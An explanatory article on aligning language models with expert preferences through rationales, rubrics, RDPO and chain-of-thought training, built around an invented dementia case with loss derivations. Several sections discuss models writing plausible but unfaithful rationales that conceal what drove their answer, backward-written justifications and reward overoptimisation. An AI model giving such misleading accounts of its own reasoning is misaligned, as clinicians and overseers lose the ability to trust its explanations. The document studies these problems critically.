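# Using expert rationales and domain knowledge to align language models with expert preferences

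## Expert reasons as training material, and what faithfulness means

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers align a model with expert preferences by training it further on examples of good professional work and on professionals' judgements of its answers. The simplest judgement is that one answer is better than another. Experts can also give their reasons, and researchers, many of them working on medicine, have tried several ways of using those reasons in training. A model trained on reasons will write reasons of its own, but these may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer.

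### A verdict and its reasons

Suppose a patient, invented for this example, is a 74-year-old retired teacher with sixteen years of schooling who has been repeating questions for about a year. She scores 25 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and attention. An MRI scan shows moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. She carries APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. She still manages her own money, medicines and household.

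Most of these findings follow the format that Kwon, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners*, used for experiments on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Each of their patients has one of three labels: Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact. (It can be an early stage of Alzheimer's disease, so in this example the label "Alzheimer's disease" means that the patient already has dementia.)

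A model gives two answers when asked what the patient has and what should happen next. Answer A, the longer one, diagnoses Alzheimer's disease because the scan shows shrinkage and she carries APOE4, then explains to the family what to expect. Answer B is short. It diagnoses mild cognitive impairment because her score is low for her schooling but she still runs her home, and it recommends blood tests and a review of her medicines to look for treatable causes of memory loss.

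A neurologist prefers B. The neurologist explains that a score of 25 is low for someone with the patient's education, so her memory is probably not normal. She lives independently, so she doesn't have dementia. APOE4 raises the risk but doesn't confirm the diagnosis. B includes a search for treatable causes and A doesn't, although A is kinder to the family.

A typical preference dataset keeps almost none of this. It stores the question, the two answers and the fact that B won. From that record, a model could learn that shorter answers win, that milder diagnoses win, or that answers that never mention genes win. The record also counts against everything in A, including the part the neurologist liked. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a longer answer may win one comparison because it is complete, while a shorter one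 may win the next because it is concise. Without an explanation, a model may learn the wrong cue. More data helps only if the accidental cues cancel out. If the answers neurologists prefer happen to be short most of the time, a model trained on ten thousand verdicts will learn to favour short answers.

This problem is older than language models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, described it as credit assignment: many features of an example could account for its label, and the learning algorithm has to work out which ones did. Their remedy was to have an annotator go through 1,800 film reviews and highlight the phrases that justified calling each one positive or negative, eight or nine phrases per review on average. For every highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and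 they required the classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original. Accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which is about a third fewer errors. For three of the four annotators whom they timed, marking reasons as well as labels took roughly twice as long as labelling alone. (The fourth took more than four times as long.)

The same study also shows a limit of highlighting. One annotator marked the sentence "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence that a review was positive, and another marked part of the same passage as evidence that it was negative. Similarly, if an expert only highlighted "APOE4" in the teacher's record, a reader couldn't tell whether the gene counts for the diagnosis, against it, or only a little. The expert would have to explain that in writing.

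### Three forms of written reason

A diagnostic rationale is about the patient. For the teacher, it might read: "A score of 25 is below what sixteen years of schooling would predict, and the hippocampus has shrunk, so normal cognition is unlikely. She still runs her household, which is evidence against dementia. APOE4 adds risk but doesn't distinguish between the two. The diagnosis is mild cognitive impairment." A neurologist could write this without seeing answers A and B.

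A preference rationale explains why one answer in a pair is better than the other, for example, "B is better because it reads the score against her schooling and looks for treatable causes, while A treats a risk gene as proof." It adds the reason for the verdict, which is missing from the dataset. Because it compares only these two answers, it is of limited use for judging an answer C that makes a different mistake.

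A rubric applies to any answer to the question. It breaks the neurologist's opinion into separately checkable criteria, and a judge, nowadays usually another language model, decides which ones an answer meets. One for the teacher could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: names mild cognitive impairment as the likely diagnosis | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Essential: recommends a search for treatable causes of memory loss | 5 | 0 | 5 |
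| Important: reads the score of 25 against her schooling | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Important: weighs her independence at home | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Optional: tells the family what to expect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitfall: treats APOE4 as proof of Alzheimer's disease | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | −1 | 16 |

The four categories come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which applied rubrics of 7 to 20 items to medical and scientific questions. The weights follow a rubric-writing prompt that Lambert (2025) reprints in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Researchers disagree on how to score answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* compares adding up the items, as above, with having the judge read the whole list and give one overall mark. *ConRub-Med* (2026) uses no weights or pitfalls, so all its criteria are positive and count equally, and the judge must distinguish a wrong statement from a missing one.

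Each form can enter at several points, though not equally naturally at all of them.

| | Prompt | Training examples | Reward | Revision of a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic rationale | Worked example ahead of the new patient | Text to reproduce, with the diagnosis after it | Reference for a judge who checks the model's reasoning | Expert reasoning to compare with the draft |
| Preference rationale | Guidance for an automated judge | Explanation that the model learns to give for the expert's choice | Training text for the judge that sets the reward | Criticism of the draft |
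| Rubric | List of what an answer must contain | Guide for writing answers that the model will imitate | The score itself | Checklist for the rewrite |

The prompt and the revision step leave the model itself unchanged. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a revision tool of this kind in *ClinAlign*. It classifies a question by features such as urgency and the user's expertise, fetches the principles physicians have approved for that situation, and turns them into a rubric that the model uses to rewrite its draft.

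### How training uses them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. The model receives the teacher's findings and answer B, and training raises the probability of each successive token of B. Answer A is not used, so the model gets no example of what to avoid. If the training example includes a diagnostic rationale, the model learns to reproduce that too.

A reward model learns from both answers. It is usually a language model with its output stage modified to produce a single number, and training pushes B's number above A's. The answering model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the answering model towards answers that score well. The score is a stand-in for the neurologist's opinion. Lambert devotes a chapter to how training too hard on such a stand-in produces answers that keep scoring better but are no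 longer what anyone wanted.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same stored pairs without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of B and A, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. Often both probabilities fall, but A's falls further.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question. Each answer gets a score from a reward model, a rubric or a check of the diagnosis. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so if only the diagnosis is scored, a rationale that reaches the correct diagnosis of "mild cognitive impairment" through a false claim about APOE4 is reinforced as much as a sound one.

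In chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and any of these methods can train it to do so. Kwon and colleagues apply this to diagnosis. The model writes a rationale from the patient's findings, then a diagnosis from both the findings and the rationale. Because everything the model has written becomes input for the next token, the rationale can influence the diagnosis, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it does.

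### Who writes the reasons

Expert time is expensive, and since 2022 models have written many of the rationales that other models learn from. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method in *STaR*. They gave a model about ten worked examples with rationales and had it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a large dataset. They kept the rationales that led to the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. For questions the model got wrong, they supplied the correct answer as a hint and had it write a rationale leading to that answer. On a test of commonsense questions, the final model scored 72.5%, 12.5 points better than the same model trained on answers alone.

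The filter in this recipe checks only the answer, so a poor argument for the right conclusion passes. Zelikman and colleagues also delete the hint before training, so a rationale that the model worked out backward from the answer looks like one it found unaided. This trains the model to present a justification for an answer it was given as the reasoning that led to it.

Backward rationales are now common in all three forms. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4 the patient's findings and the correct diagnosis and had it write the reasoning that connects them. Just and colleagues had ordinary language models explain preferences already recorded in the dataset. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics after seeing both answers and the physicians' choice, but one physician then corrected each draft, a second audited the corrections, and the rubric was kept only if both agreed. *Rubrics as Rewards*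 has models write the rubrics from reference answers because human-written ones are scarce. However, *ConRub-Med* cites a benchmark, RubricBench, which found that model-written rubrics persistently fall short of expert-written ones.

"Expert reasons" range from text a physician wrote to text a model wrote to fit a physician's verdict. A rationale written backward from a verdict may be medically sound, but it doesn't record how the physician reached that verdict.

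### Correct, convincing and faithful

Suppose a trained model is given the teacher's record, answers "mild cognitive impairment" and gives a rationale. The answer may be correct. The rationale may be medically correct, meaning its claims are true and support the conclusion. The rationale may also convince a neurologist, and it may reflect what actually produced the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the last two properties plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that researchers often conflate the two. None of the four properties guarantees another. A model can get the diagnosis right while falsely claiming that APOE4 protects against Alzheimer's disease. It can also list true facts in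 an order no neurologist would accept, or include a false one in a paragraph so fluent that a busy reader doesn't question it.

Unfaithfulness is hard to detect when the diagnosis and the rationale both look right. Suppose the teacher's record opens with a letter from her family doctor that ends "probable mild cognitive impairment". The model gives that diagnosis with a rationale that discusses her schooling, her score, her household and the gene, and the neurologist agrees with every sentence. An experimenter then changes the end of the letter to "probable Alzheimer's disease" and leaves the findings alone. The model switches to Alzheimer's disease, with an equally fluent rationale about the hippocampus and APOE4. Next, the experimenter restores the original letter, lowers the score to 14 and adds that she can no longer dress herself. The model goes back to mild cognitive impairment. Its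 diagnosis depends on the letter, which its rationale never mentions.

The original answer and its rationale were medically correct, and the specialist liked the rationale, but it was still unfaithful. The harm comes when the next patient's family doctor is wrong, because the model will repeat the doctor's mistake and support it with a specialist's argument. Jacovi and Goldberg call a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a doctor accepts such an explanation without checking it and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

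Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot, even in principle, judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. By their argument, even a more careful neurologist could not have caught the problem by reading. Readers' ratings measure plausibility, and better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting predictions with sensible-looking highlights, although the highlights have no connection to how the system made its prediction.

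This is a problem for training on expert reasons. A rationale that hides the model's reliance on the referral letter gets full marks under a rubric that rewards the neurologist's considerations. The rationale "the referral letter suggests mild cognitive impairment, so that is the diagnosis" would be faithful, but any neurologist would mark it down. Preference training would therefore tend to remove the one rationale that reveals this reliance. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly observed that in older systems, where a separate text generator learned from human-written explanations, plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed.

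Expert reasons could still help without a guarantee of faithfulness. If a model learns to write about schooling and independence before it commits to a diagnosis, the diagnosis might come to depend on what it has written. Whether it does is an empirical question, probably without a yes-or-no answer. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation is an approximation that loses information. They propose asking how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. The model in the example might give fairly faithful rationales for patients who arrive without a letter and unfaithful ones for everyone else.

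## What formal analysis says a stated reason adds to a preference

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics. A person is teaching a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, and every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model can match all of the person's choices by tracking colour, and it may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. The stated reason "because it is large" would prevent this if the training procedure could use it.

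The neurologist's choice of answer B over answer A leaves the same gap. Just and colleagues try to fill it by adding the explanation as a term in the DPO formula. The resulting formula shows fairly precisely what a reason can influence under this method.

### The loss for a plain preference

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns hidden scores into chances of winning a comparison. If $u(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that the expert prefers B to A is

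$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(x,B) - u(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

B has a 50% chance of being chosen when the difference is 0, a 73% chance when it is 1, and a 95% chance when it is 3. A reward model learns $u$ by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model $\pi$ that writes high-scoring answers without moving far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen copy of the starting model. It maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the copy's. This problem has an exact solution:

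$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

$C(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Rafailov and colleagues, who devised DPO, avoided it by solving the equation for the score:

$$u(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log C(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

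The Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two scores, and $C(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that depends only on probabilities the model can report:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised B's log-probability by 2 and lowered A's by 1, relative to the frozen copy. The logarithms are natural, so B is now about 7.4 times as likely as before and A about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, the implied probability that B wins is $\sigma(0.3)$ = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69.

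Changes to the weights that widen the gap equally also lower the loss equally, whether the model has picked up B's search for treatable causes or B's brevity. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists two known weaknesses of DPO: it can exploit response length, and wrong or flipped labels can distort what the model learns.

### The extra term for the reason

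Just and colleagues ask for the probability of seeing both the choice and the expert's rationale $R$. By the chain rule of probability, this splits into two factors:

$$P(B \succ A,\, R \mid x) = P(B \succ A \mid x)\cdot P(R \mid x,\, B \succ A)$$

The DPO formula already supplies the probability of the choice. For the probability of the rationale, they show the model the question, both answers and the verdict, ask it to explain the verdict, and read off the probability it gives to the recorded explanation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. They then add a weight $\gamma$ on the rationale:

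$$L_{\text{RDPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(R \mid x,\, B \succ A)$$

They call the method rationale-DPO, or RDPO. Suppose the neurologist's explanation is fifty tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of about 0.67. The whole explanation then has a log-probability of about −20. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, it adds 0.2 to the loss, for a total of about 0.75.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters more than this example suggests. The chain rule gives a weight of 1, and any other value reflects a decision about how much explaining should count relative to choosing. Just and colleagues report using 2.0 for their main results, but the example command published with their code sets it to 0.001.

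| Weight $\gamma$ | Preference term | Rationale term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.55 | 40.00 | 40.55 |

The formula sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the rationale. An implementation that averaged them over the fifty tokens would get 0.8 in the last row instead of 40, so the two published values may not be on the same scale. If they are on the same scale, the model at 2.0 is mostly learning to write explanations, because raising the explanation's log-probability by 1 would lower the loss by 2, while widening the gap between B and A by 1 would lower it by about 0.04.

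The preference term doesn't contain $R$, so adding the rationale term leaves it unchanged at any weight. The rationale can affect which answers the model favours only because both terms adjust the same model parameters. Learning to explain why a search for treatable causes is good may therefore make the model more inclined to recommend one. This is plausible, much as practice at one task can help with a related one, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Zaidan and colleagues' method for film reviews was stricter, because deleting a highlighted phrase had to lower the classifier's confidence.

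In RDPO, the model learns to explain a verdict it has already received, so its rationales are backward rationales. When a patient's family asks the trained model a question, it writes an answer without first comparing two candidates or explaining a choice.

### A bound on how much data the model needs

Just and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rationales should reduce the data needed. It concerns the generalisation error, the average gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. They build on Xu and Raginsky's (2017) result that a model can't have overfitted its training data very much if its weights retain little information about the particular examples in it.

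Let $S$ be the question with its two answers, $Z$ the verdict and $R$ the rationale. $H$ stands for entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, and $H(R \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $R$ once $Z$ is known. Mutual information, $I$, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For $n$ training examples, and a constant $c$ that reflects how widely the loss varies, the bounds are

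$$\text{with rationales:}\quad \text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta_1\big)}$$

$$\text{without rationales:}\quad \text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + I(\theta;S \mid Z)\big)}$$

Both brackets contain $I(\theta;Z)$, what the weights retain about the verdicts, which should be similar with and without rationales. Rationales could reduce what the weights retain about the questions and answers beyond the verdicts. Without rationales, this is $I(\theta;S \mid Z)$, which may be large because the model has to learn from anything in the text that predicts the verdict. With rationales, the theorem assumes that it is at most $\delta$, then adds $\eta_1$ for the rationales themselves. To use invented numbers, if the bracket is 900 without rationales and 225 with them, the bound halves, and a quarter of the data would give the same guarantee as training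 without rationales.

The theorem needs three conditions. First, $H(Z \mid R)$ must be small, so the rationale has to reveal the verdict. Second, the weights must retain at most $\delta$ of information about $S$ beyond what $Z$ and $R$ contain. Just and colleagues give what they call a partial justification for this condition. Third, $H(R \mid Z)$ must be at most $\eta_1$, so knowing the verdict must be almost enough to predict the rationale.

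This last condition is very hard for an expert's explanation to meet. A verdict between two answers has an entropy of at most one bit, so

$$H(R) \le H(Z) + H(R \mid Z) \le 1 + \eta_1$$

If $\eta_1$ is small, the rationale can carry little more than one bit. But if the neurologist has just eight standard reasons for a verdict and uses them equally often, $H(R \mid Z)$ is already three bits. If each of 12,000 training pairs has its own explanation, identifying the one that belongs to a pair takes more than 13 bits, and the verdict supplies at most one. The mention of sixteen years of schooling makes the neurologist's explanation useful, but it also raises $H(R \mid Z)$ because nobody could have predicted it from the fact that B won.

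The problem gets worse with more data. In the proof, the information in question is what the weights retain about the whole training set, so $\eta_1$ has to cover all $n$ rationales together. If each one adds its own three bits, $\eta_1$ grows in proportion to $n$, cancels the $n$ in the denominator, and leaves a contribution to the error bound that never shrinks. This doesn't mean that detailed rationales are bad for learning. $H(R \mid Z)$ is only a ceiling on what the weights retain about the rationales, and a model might retain much less. But in that case the theorem isn't what explains the benefit. (It also compares two upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't by itself imply a lower error.)

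The theorem also assumes that the model is given the rationale and predicts the verdict, whereas the RDPO loss trains it to produce the rationale given the verdict. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that loss without further argument. Nor would anyone use the model the way the theorem assumes, since the neurologist would have to explain each verdict before the model predicted it.

An appendix simplifies the rationale to a binary variable that points to one answer or the other. If the question and answers make both verdicts equally likely, a rationale that points to the right answer 90% of the time adds 0.53 bits of information about the verdict. One that is always right adds 1 bit, and one that is right half the time adds none. If the text of the answers already makes the verdict 90% predictable, a perfect rationale adds only 0.47 bits. Just and colleagues conclude that rationales help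 most where predictions from the answers alone are overconfident.

But the training data already contains the preference label. By this measure, the ideal explanation simply restates that label, as in "B is better", because it always indicates the correct preference. Such an explanation also satisfies both entropy conditions of the main theorem, with $H(R \mid Z)$ and $H(Z \mid R)$ equal to zero, but it would teach the model nothing beyond the label.

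### What happened in the experiments

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Just and colleagues took 12,000 training pairs from each of two general-purpose preference datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. For most of the tests, they generated the rationales with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained the same model on them. They then used GPT-4o to compare how the trained models answered 512 held-out questions from each dataset.

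On Orca, plain DPO levelled off at about a 60% win rate against a supervised fine-tuned model after 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached that level with 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. When GPT-4o compared the two methods directly, RDPO trained on only 1,000 pairs beat DPO trained on 11,000 or 12,000, and with more data its win rate rose above 60% on both datasets. Training on a pair takes more computation when it includes a rationale, but human judgements usually cost more than computation. Rationales also helped ORPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use the frozen copy, which won 55% of comparisons with rationales against 43% for the version without them.

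The length of the answers changed a lot as well.

| Training data | Average answer length, DPO | Average answer length, RDPO | Trivia questions correct, DPO | Trivia questions correct, RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 2,021 | 364 | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 | 31.5% | 33.1% |

In one way this is good evidence that the models learned a preference from the rationales that the labels alone had not taught. Preferred answers in Orca are shorter than rejected ones on average (784 characters against 978), yet the plain DPO model rambled. Many of the rationales describe conciseness as a strength, and the models trained on them wrote concisely.

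However, GPT-4o was told to choose the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". This favors a model trained on text that praises conciseness, so it is unclear how much of the win rate reflects better content. The trivia scores, which don't depend on the judge, rose by only 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. But rationales also improved results for both Mistral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test that includes a correction for length, so brevity is probably not the whole explanation.

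Just and colleagues compared general rationales, such as "answers the question directly", with detailed ones that discuss the content of the answers. The models learned faster from general rationales, which Just and colleagues take as support for the theorem, since general reasons vary less from pair to pair. Both kinds beat DPO in more than 57% of comparisons with 3,000 pairs. The ranking also depended on the model. For the base version of Mistral, detailed rationales did as well as or better than general ones at five of the six weights tested, while for Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, detailed rationales gave no advantage over plain DPO at all. (None of the weights in this comparison was below 1, so it doesn't cover the much smaller value in the published code.)

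One published example makes the detailed rationales look less reliable than their name suggests. The preferred answer to a question about which organs secrete certain hormones names the kidneys. Mistral's general rationale is that the rejected answer goes into excessive detail, but its detailed rationale for the same pair is that the rejected answer doesn't name the hormones or their functions. At least one of these must be wrong about the rejected answer. Mistral was told which answer was preferred and generated a reason to fit, and evidently it could generate contradictory reasons for the same preference.

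Just and colleagues tested whether the content of the rationales matters by corrupting it. When they shuffled detailed rationales among the pairs, so that each explanation belonged to some other question, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the model lost 87% to 10%. So the explanations affect the answers, even though the preference term doesn't include them. But both comparisons are with RDPO on intact rationales, not with plain DPO. They show that bad reasons do harm relative to good ones, but not how much of the gap is benefit from the good reasons and how much is damage from training a model, at a weight of 2.0, to produce text unrelated to the question.

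No expert wrote or checked these rationales or judged the answers, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The results support the claim that machine-written explanations can make preference training more efficient for small models. At best, they suggest that a neurologist's explanations of clinical answers would do the same.

### Making the preference depend on the reason

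Later methods have given the reason a more direct role. Hwang and colleagues represent each robot trajectory as a vector (a list of numbers) and use a frozen language model to turn the stated reason into a vector of the same kind. They split the trajectory's vector into one part parallel to the reason's vector and one perpendicular to it, and each part contributes separately to the reward. Their loss requires the parallel part to predict the person's choice.

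A toy example with two features, size and colour, shows the difference. A large red box has the values (3, 2), a small blue box has (1, 0), and the reward is the sum of the two values. The red box scores 4 points more, 2 from size and 2 from colour, which satisfies an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. But at test time, a large blue box (3, 0) and a small red box (1, 2) tie at 3. If the person explained the original preference with "because it is large", the new loss counts only the 2 points from size towards that preference. One variant also penalises the squared difference in everything else, here 2² = 4, which pushes the model to stop rewarding colour. The large box then wins both comparisons.

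That variant suits tasks where a few reasons recur and little else differs between the options. A looser variant requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than everything else does, which is more realistic if people mention one reason among several. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy at predicting preferences when such misleading cues change, and up to twice the success rate on new tasks. One baseline keeps the ordinary preference loss and adds a separate loss term for the reason, much as RDPO does. The results suggest that it matters where the reason enters the objective, but they come from simulated robots and short reasons such as "avoids collisions". A single direction may not capture a neurologist's paragraph that weighs one finding against another.

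In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options and then see sentences describing what the preference model would infer from their choice. They affirm or edit each inference, and their responses shape a Bradley-Terry model's prior, its starting estimate of how much each feature matters to them. This lets an expert reject an accidental cue by name, as the neurologist could by striking out "prefers shorter answers" after choosing B. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) instead has a language model distil people's justifications into general principles, which, like a rubric, can apply to answers that nobody compared. Its final training step is ordinary DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1.

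### Why imitating reasons does not require faithfulness

All of these methods concern the reasons people give for their preferences. The other common approach is to train a model to write a diagnostic rationale and then a diagnosis. The loss again splits by the chain rule. For a case with rationale $R$ and diagnosis $D$,

$$-\log P(R, D \mid \text{case}) = -\log P(R \mid \text{case}) - \log P(D \mid \text{case}, R)$$

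The notation $P(D \mid \text{case}, R)$ means that the model has both the rationale and the case, including the family doctor's letter, available when it writes the diagnosis. The diagnosis need not follow from the rationale, although the notation makes it look as though it does.

Two models trained on the retired teacher's record could each give the neurologist's rationale a log-probability of −20 and the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 20.02. One model might work out the diagnosis from the rationale it has just written, while the other copies the diagnosis from the letter and would do so whatever rationale it had written. If the case already determines the diagnosis, the loss does not favor the first model over the second.

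Ignoring the rationale increases a model's average loss by at least the mutual information $I(D; R \mid \text{case})$, the information the rationale adds about the diagnosis beyond what is in the case. This is zero if the case settles the diagnosis. If the case leaves an 80% chance of mild cognitive impairment and a 20% chance of Alzheimer's disease, and the rationale settles the question, ignoring it increases the average loss by at least 0.50 nats. Training would then favour a model that uses the rationale.

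If the letters are right 95% of the time, a model that relies on them alone incurs an average loss of about 0.20 on the diagnosis, so training still puts some pressure on the model to improve. But it can improve by reading the test score and the household information directly, still without using the rationale. The model also incurs a much larger loss, about 20, on the wording of the rationale, so most of the training signal concerns how to write like a neurologist.

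The faithful and unfaithful models have the same loss, so only tests that change the inputs or the rationale can show which one training has produced.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, develop a theory that shows how this ambiguity hinders learning. Unlike in the theorem of Just and colleagues, the model has to reproduce the reasoning. The learner sees training cases with the expert's reasoning and answer, chooses a rule that matches both in every case, and is then tested only on its answers. The theory is used to work out how many training cases guarantee an error rate below some level $\varepsilon$.

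They consider every candidate rule whose answers differ from the expert's on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. For each such rule, they calculate how often it nevertheless agrees with the expert on both the reasoning and the answer. The chain-of-thought information $I_{\text{CoT}}$ is minus the logarithm of the highest of these agreement rates. For a finite set of candidate rules $\mathcal{H}$, and a tolerated chance $\delta$ of failure, a sufficient number of examples is

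$$m = \frac{\log |\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta)}{I_{\text{CoT}}}$$

With answers alone, $\varepsilon$ replaces $I_{\text{CoT}}$. For 1,000 candidate rules, a 5% chance of failure and a target error $\varepsilon$ of 1%, answers alone require about 990 examples. If every bad rule matches the expert on both reasoning and answer in at most half the cases, $I_{\text{CoT}}$ is at least 0.69, and 15 examples with reasoning are enough.

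A single unfaithful rule can cancel this large reduction. One such rule copies the letter's diagnosis but still writes the neurologist's rationale. If the letters are wrong slightly more than 1% of the time, this rule matches the expert's reasoning in every case and the expert's answer in almost 99%. Adding it to the candidates lowers $I_{\text{CoT}}$ to about 0.01 and raises the requirement back to nearly 1,000. Altabaa and colleagues state that observing the reasoning gives no statistical advantage when the set of rules allows any way of reasoning to go with any way of answering. A large language model is flexible enough that this possibility is hard to exclude, although the way training searches among the possible rules may still make some much more likely than others.

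The theory works best when the reasoning is a record of the computation. In one example, a simple machine reads a string one symbol at a time, and the reasoning is the list of states it passes through. A rule that gets the states right will normally get the answer right. Even an entirely honest expert's written explanation leaves out most of what went into the judgement, so it isn't a record of this kind.

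Reasons can also make learning worse. Altabaa and colleagues show that if some candidate rule gives perfect answers but no candidate can reproduce the reasoning, then choosing the rule that best fits reasoning and answers together guarantees nothing. Every rule fails on every example, so the examples don't distinguish between them, while training on the answers alone would have worked. A clinical version might be a neurologist who mentions how the patient hesitated in conversation. If the record doesn't include that, a model can't learn to derive it and can only learn to make up something similar. (The example in the theory is extreme, since it counts any mismatch in the reasoning as a complete failure, and real training gives partial credit for each token.)

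### How a backward rationale gives away the answer

Writers who already know the diagnosis tend to reveal it in the rationale. They may state it outright, as in "these findings are consistent with mild cognitive impairment". They may also reveal it through the facts they choose, such as by mentioning that the patient runs her own household but omitting that her hippocampus has shrunk. Researchers call this label leakage, and it distorts both the evaluation of rationales and training on them.

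A common way to score a rationale is to measure how much it helps a second model predict the label, but a sentence that only restates the question with its answer scores highly on that test. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) call such rationales vacuous. One of their examples is "mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", given as the rationale for an answer about where to keep mushrooms fresh. Their own score uses the vacuous sentence as a baseline and measures how much more probable the label becomes when the real rationale is added. On a set of commonsense questions, two older measures gave vacuous rationales high scores, while the new one gave them low scores. It can still give a positive score to a rationale for a wrong answer if the rationale adds information supporting that answer, so it doesn't replace checking whether the answer is correct.

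In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that the baseline sentence contains the answer, which can leave almost nothing for a good rationale to add. They use a small model to find the words in a rationale that predict the label on their own. They then generate versions of the rationale with those words altered to suit each possible label, and train the evaluating model to make predictions that don't depend on those words. The results on true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning were as follows.

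| Rationale | Score without the correction | Score with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts followed by the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without the correction, a sentence stating only that the answer is true scores more than five times as high as the facts that support the answer. Adding those facts to the sentence does not change its score. The same flaw makes "B is better" the ideal rationale in the theory of Just and colleagues.

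In training, leakage changes what the model learns at each step. If the rationale names the diagnosis, training can easily push $P(D \mid \text{case}, R)$ towards 1, because the model only has to copy a phrase from a few tokens earlier. The diagnosis then does depend on the rationale, and editing the phrase would probably change it. But the model determined the diagnosis while writing the rationale, and $P(R \mid \text{case})$ can depend on the referral letter. A rationale can therefore control the final answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. This can happen in any framework that trains on backward rationales, including the clinical one by Kwon and colleagues, and it complicates tests of faithfulness that edit the rationale.

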